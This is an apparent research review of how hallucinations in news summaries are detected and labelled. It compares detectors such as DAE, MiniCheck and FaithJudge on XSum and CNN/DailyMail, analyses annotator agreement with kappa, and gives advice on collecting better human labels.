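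Within XSum, labels on some systems' summaries helped to judge other systems' summaries. When Goyal and Durrett left one system's summaries out of the training data and tested DAE on them, it scored between 74% and 85%, about the same as when they included some of them. This test is weaker than it appears, because the 2,000 training summaries consisted of four from other sources for each of the 500 articles, so DAE had already seen labelled summaries of every test article. Better evidence comes from AggreFact, where DAE had the best XSum result on summaries by stronger models, at about 70%.

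### Why the training data did not carry over

Goyal and Durrett attribute the failure on XSum to a difference in the type of error. Swapping names and numbers changes details given in the article, whereas XSum models often add information that isn't there.

This can't be the whole explanation, because low-ranked paraphrases do sometimes add new material, and training on them didn't help either. Another likely cause is that both methods treat the original reference summary as faithful, while most of XSum's references are not. In an example from Durmus and colleagues, the article mentions a "Ms Wood" and the reference calls her "Plaid Cymru leader Leanne Wood". Artificial training data would count that reference as correct, so the detectors may have learned to accept the kind of addition that human annotators mark as an error.

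Detectors trained on human labels from XSum also did poorly on CNN/DailyMail. The best one scored only 55.9%, 21 points below DAE trained on swaps. Summarization models trained on CNN/DailyMail more often combine parts of the article incorrectly. In one of Durmus and colleagues' examples, the article says that the footballers Ross Wallace and Steven Reid could return from injury, but the summary says "Dean Marney and Steven Reid". A detector that mainly learned to look for outside material can easily miss this kind of mistake.

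The 55.9% may understate how well a detector can transfer, because its threshold also has to suit the dataset. When Tang and colleagues set DAE's thresholds using CNN/DailyMail labels, it reached 59% to 70% on that dataset, depending on which generation of models wrote the summaries. So a small number of labels from the new dataset can recover part of the loss without retraining.

### Do newer detectors still need human labels?

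Goyal and Durrett's results apply to the artificial errors of 2021, and language models can now write more varied ones. MiniCheck, a detector from 2024, was trained on hallucinated examples that GPT-4 wrote. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, its 355-million-parameter version had a balanced accuracy of 74% to 76% on AggreFact's newest summaries. Those summaries come from both CNN/DailyMail and XSum, so the result doesn't show how well MiniCheck does on XSum alone, but artificial training data can clearly be useful now.

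Artificial errors are still much easier to find than natural ones. In a 2026 study of question answering, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters separately on each benchmark's training labels. It had an F1 score of 0.996 on HaluEval, which contains wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was prompted to write. It scored 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, both of which contain mistakes that models made without being asked to.

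Human training labels also matter less now that a general language model can act as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given only a written instruction, scored 0.69 on TRIVIA+ and 0.62 on RAGTruth. The fine-tuned model did slightly worse than Claude on one benchmark and slightly better on the other.

Human labels are harder to replace for testing. Chen and colleagues had a language model label TRIVIA+, and about 75% of its labels were correct. They scored several detectors against both these labels and the human ones. A Claude judge with a few examples in its prompt had an F1 score of 0.93 against the model's labels and 0.69 against the human labels. The gap was much smaller for the fine-tuned Mistral model, which scored 0.71 and 0.66. The Claude judge most likely gained more because similar judges make the same mistakes, so when one supplies the test labels, the other gets credit for those mistakes.

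### FaithJudge

Human labels can also serve as examples for a language model that judges summaries, as in FaithJudge, a method Tamber and colleagues introduced in 2025. The examples come from *FaithBench*, where annotators labelled ten summaries of each of 75 articles, each summary written by a different model. To judge one of these summaries, FaithJudge gives the language model the article and the other nine summaries, along with the words that annotators marked, the relevant passages of the article and the type of each hallucination.

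The next table compares each judge's balanced accuracy on *FaithBench* with its best result from three ordinary prompts without examples.

| Judge | Without labelled summaries | With nine labelled summaries |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high setting | 68.8% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.9% | 71.9% |
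| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 60.9% | 60.8% |

Five of the six judges gained 9 to 15 points, while the sixth, the small Llama model, gained nothing. Adding more examples mainly helped the judge catch unfaithful summaries, but the judge also passed slightly fewer faithful ones. Combining the votes of several judges did no better than using o3-mini alone.

The examples probably help because they come from the same article. If an annotator has already marked "a lorry hit it" in one summary, the judge only has to recognise the same claim in another. Chen and colleagues gave their Claude judge only three labelled examples, taken from other questions, and its F1 score on TRIVIA+ stayed at 0.69. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but they suggest that a few general examples cannot replace labels on the text being judged.

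A newspaper couldn't use FaithJudge to check a summary of this morning's article, because nobody has yet labelled nine other summaries of that article. It suits a leaderboard, where researchers label summaries of a fixed set of articles once and then judge every new model on those articles. When all types of hallucination counted, FaithJudge ranked 6 of the 45 possible pairs of *FaithBench*'s ten models in a different order from the human labels. The detector behind Tamber and colleagues' older leaderboard reversed 16 pairs.

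FaithJudge also has trouble with true additions. Of 84 summaries that annotators had labelled "benign", o3-mini called 34 unfaithful and 50 faithful. When o3-mini could also answer "benign", it did so for only 10 of them. The 84.0% figure excludes these summaries and the 67 "questionable" ones.

A judge that learns from annotators may also copy their errors, and Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in *FaithBench*. The 84% therefore measures agreement with a particular group of annotators, and its reliability depends on their judgment.

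### How far annotators agree

Durmus and colleagues had five workers judge each sentence and reported the share who agreed with the majority. That share was 70% to 72% for the systems trained on XSum and 76% to 95% for those trained on CNN/DailyMail. They concluded that people, too, find errors harder to catch in more abstractive summaries.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline for chance agreement. If five people vote by tossing coins, on average 69% of them will be in the majority. If they vote at random but say "faithful" 95% of the time, about 95% will be in the majority. The last column below shows the agreement random voting would produce at each system's actual rate of "faithful" votes, calculated here assuming independent votes.

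| System | "Faithful" votes | Agreement with the majority | Agreement expected from random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CNN/DailyMail** | | | |
| Pointer-Generator | 70% | 77% | 75% |
| FastRL | 68% | 77% | 74% |
| BottomUp | 64% | 76% | 72% |
| BertSum | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **XSum** | | | |
| Pointer-Generator | 40% | 72% | 70% |
| TConvS2S | 39% | 70% | 71% |
| BertSum | 61% | 70% | 70% |

On XSum, the workers agreed hardly more often than expected by chance. The same is true of the 95% agreement on BertSum's CNN/DailyMail summaries, because nearly all the votes were "faithful" and the few dissenting votes apparently seldom fell on the same sentence. The lower percentages on XSum therefore come largely from a more even split between the two answers, and they are weak evidence that XSum is harder to judge.

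The average scores are still informative because the workers responded to differences between systems. They voted "faithful" far more often for BertSum on CNN/DailyMail than for the Pointer-Generator on XSum. But their labels for individual sentences are a poor basis for testing a metric, which may be one reason most metrics had correlations near zero on Durmus and colleagues' XSum sentences.

*Kappa* corrects for chance agreement. If $A_o$ is the observed agreement between readers and $A_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

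$$\kappa = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}.$$

Suppose two readers each call 90 of 100 summaries faithful. By chance alone, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5, which means their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect.

Tang and colleagues list annotator agreement for most of the collections in AggreFact, including SummEval, a set of ratings for CNN/DailyMail summaries.

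| Labels | Annotators | What they labelled | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | three crowd workers | sentences | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Cao and Wang | two experts | words | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| FRANK | three crowd workers | sentences | 0.53 (both datasets) | |
| SummEval | five crowd workers and three researchers | summaries | 0.70 | |
| Maynez and colleagues | three trained annotators | spans | | 0.80 |
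| Cao and colleagues | two researchers and three students | entities | | 0.81 |

(Wang and colleagues' figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure. Pagnoni and colleagues themselves report 0.58 for FRANK.)

In both studies with separate figures for the two datasets, agreement was lower on XSum. This suggests that XSum summaries are harder to judge, and it is better evidence of that than the raw percentages are. But the two highest agreement values in the table also come from XSum, so agreement on XSum is not always low. Cao and colleagues' annotators judged one name or number at a time and could search online, which leaves less room for disagreement than judging a whole sentence. Kappa also depends on how common each label is, so small differences between studies mean little.

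In FRANK, Pagnoni and colleagues' dataset, workers agreed with the majority 91% of the time on whether a sentence was faithful. High agreement was partly to be expected, because random labels from three workers would give 75%, and FRANK includes copied sentences, which Durmus and colleagues had left out as too easy. The workers found it harder to name an error than to notice one. Even for sentences that all three had called unfaithful, kappa for the type of error was only 0.39.

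### When two sets of labels conflict

Agreement within a team does not guarantee agreement between teams. All of the roughly 1,000 XSum summaries in FRANK came from Maynez and colleagues' collection, so they have two independent sets of labels. The 98 summaries with conflicting labels that Tang and colleagues settled by hand all come from this overlap. (Two more conflicts involved FRANK and SummEval.)

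About one summary in ten was disputed. Only about 80 of the XSum summaries in FRANK were faithful by FRANK's own count, so there were more disputed summaries than faithful ones.

Balanced accuracy magnifies such errors because it gives the small faithful group as much weight as the large unfaithful one. If a dataset has 920 unfaithful summaries and 80 faithful ones, and annotators mislabel 5% of each group, they will call 46 unfaithful summaries faithful and 4 faithful ones unfaithful. A perfect detector would then agree with the labels on only 76 of the 122 summaries labelled faithful (62%) and 874 of the 878 labelled unfaithful (99.5%), so its measured balanced accuracy would be just 81%.

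Tang and colleagues decided against relabelling the collections on a large scale because competing versions of the same dataset would cause confusion. The other labels in AggreFact therefore still reflect the rules and mistakes of the original studies.

### Checking old labels with language models

Language models can suggest which labels to recheck. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 1,600 summaries from SummEval and 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries that Wang and colleagues had collected labels for. Each model had to give a reason and quote the first unsupported words it found.

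At least one model disagreed with the human label on 41 of Wang and colleagues' summaries and on 242 from SummEval. Two of the researchers then re-judged all 41 and the first 100 of the 242. They worked separately at first, agreeing on 88% of the 41 and 83% of the 100, and then discussed the rest.

| | Wang and colleagues' labels | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts re-judged | 41 | 100 |
| Labels changed | 22 | 78 |
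| Changed from faithful to unfaithful | 16 | 56 |
| Changed from unfaithful to faithful | 6 | 22 |

(The counts of changed labels are worked out here from the percentages in the paper.)

When both models disagreed with the human label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from the first set and 55 of 63 from the second. When only one model disagreed, they sided with it in 26 of 35 cases if it was Gemini but only 4 of 22 if it was GPT-5 Mini.

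Correction changed about 9% of Wang and colleagues' CNN/DailyMail labels, mostly from faithful to unfaithful, which suggests that the original annotators had overlooked mistakes. On the corrected labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 88% to 96% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86% to 90%, so some of their apparent errors were probably errors in the benchmark.

But the procedure favoured the models. The adjudicators saw the models' reasons and quotations before deciding, while the original label came with no explanation. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a majority of five votes, two of which came from the models. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination. A mistake that both models shared with the original annotators would never have been reviewed.

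Seo and colleagues' 2025 corrections give a further reason for caution. They more than halved the number of unfaithful examples in the CNN/DailyMail part of the sample, while Atasoy and colleagues' corrections mostly changed labels from faithful to unfaithful. The studies covered different summaries, so they may both be right. But a second round of labelling has its own standard of strictness, so newer labels are not necessarily better.

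Atasoy and colleagues did not examine XSum, where Seo and colleagues' corrections had barely changed the number of unfaithful examples.

### Collecting better labels

Annotators should mark the unsupported words, not just judge the summary as a whole. The marks make better training data and let later researchers see what an annotator objected to. Tang and colleagues found it easier to compare error types across studies when the labels covered less than a sentence.

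Annotators' marks help only if they cover few words. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for XSum Hallucination Annotations*, which describes a published copy of Maynez and colleagues' labels, includes a summary about the golfer Rory McIlroy taking a one-shot lead into a final round. The annotator marked the entire summary as extrinsic, so readers can't tell from the mark whether the problem was the player, the tournament or the score. Atasoy and colleagues told their models to quote as few words as possible, and the same instruction would suit human annotators.

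Several annotators are better than one, but how well they are prepared may matter more than how many there are. After two rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' annotators were individually about 77% accurate on TRIVIA+, and 89% accurate when two agreed. Pagnoni and colleagues gave their crowd workers a tutorial and an entrance test, and kept checking them with planted errors. The majority of three workers then agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.86 on about 200 items. In an earlier study by Falke and colleagues, the kappa was 0.65 with three workers and at most 0.74 even with more than nine.

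Annotators also agree more when the task is split into smaller questions. In a pilot by Pagnoni and colleagues, workers agreed less when rating whole summaries on a scale than when judging sentences. In Durmus and colleagues' pilot, workers often disagreed about nonsense such as "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3", since it is unclear whether a meaningless sentence can be faithful, so the main study screened out such sentences first.

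The instructions need a rule on whether annotators may use background knowledge. Durmus and colleagues told workers to avoid general knowledge, which would make "Plaid Cymru leader Leanne Wood" unfaithful. Maynez and colleagues' annotators accepted whatever they could infer from the article, and in a separate step annotators judged whether the unfaithful summaries were true. Goyal and Durrett point out that there is no standard rule, so what counts as faithful depends on each dataset's annotators. In their own crowd task, one summary placed Brazil's presidential palace in "the capital, Brussels", which anyone would reject. But workers without a rule could reasonably disagree about "the capital, Brasília" if the article did not name the city.

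The wording should also avoid suggesting an answer. Goyal and Durrett's instructions warned workers that "most of the claims will be at least mildly incorrect", which probably lowered the ratings of all three summarisers. This should have little effect on how the summarisers compare with each other, but it makes their absolute ratings hard to compare with those from other studies.

Researchers should publish each annotator's answers along with the combined label. The published copy of Maynez and colleagues' data identifies which of three annotators made each mark, so anyone can recount the summaries by majority vote instead of requiring all three to agree. Chen and colleagues planned to release labels for individual sentences because, under their strictest-label rule, one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer count as unfaithful.
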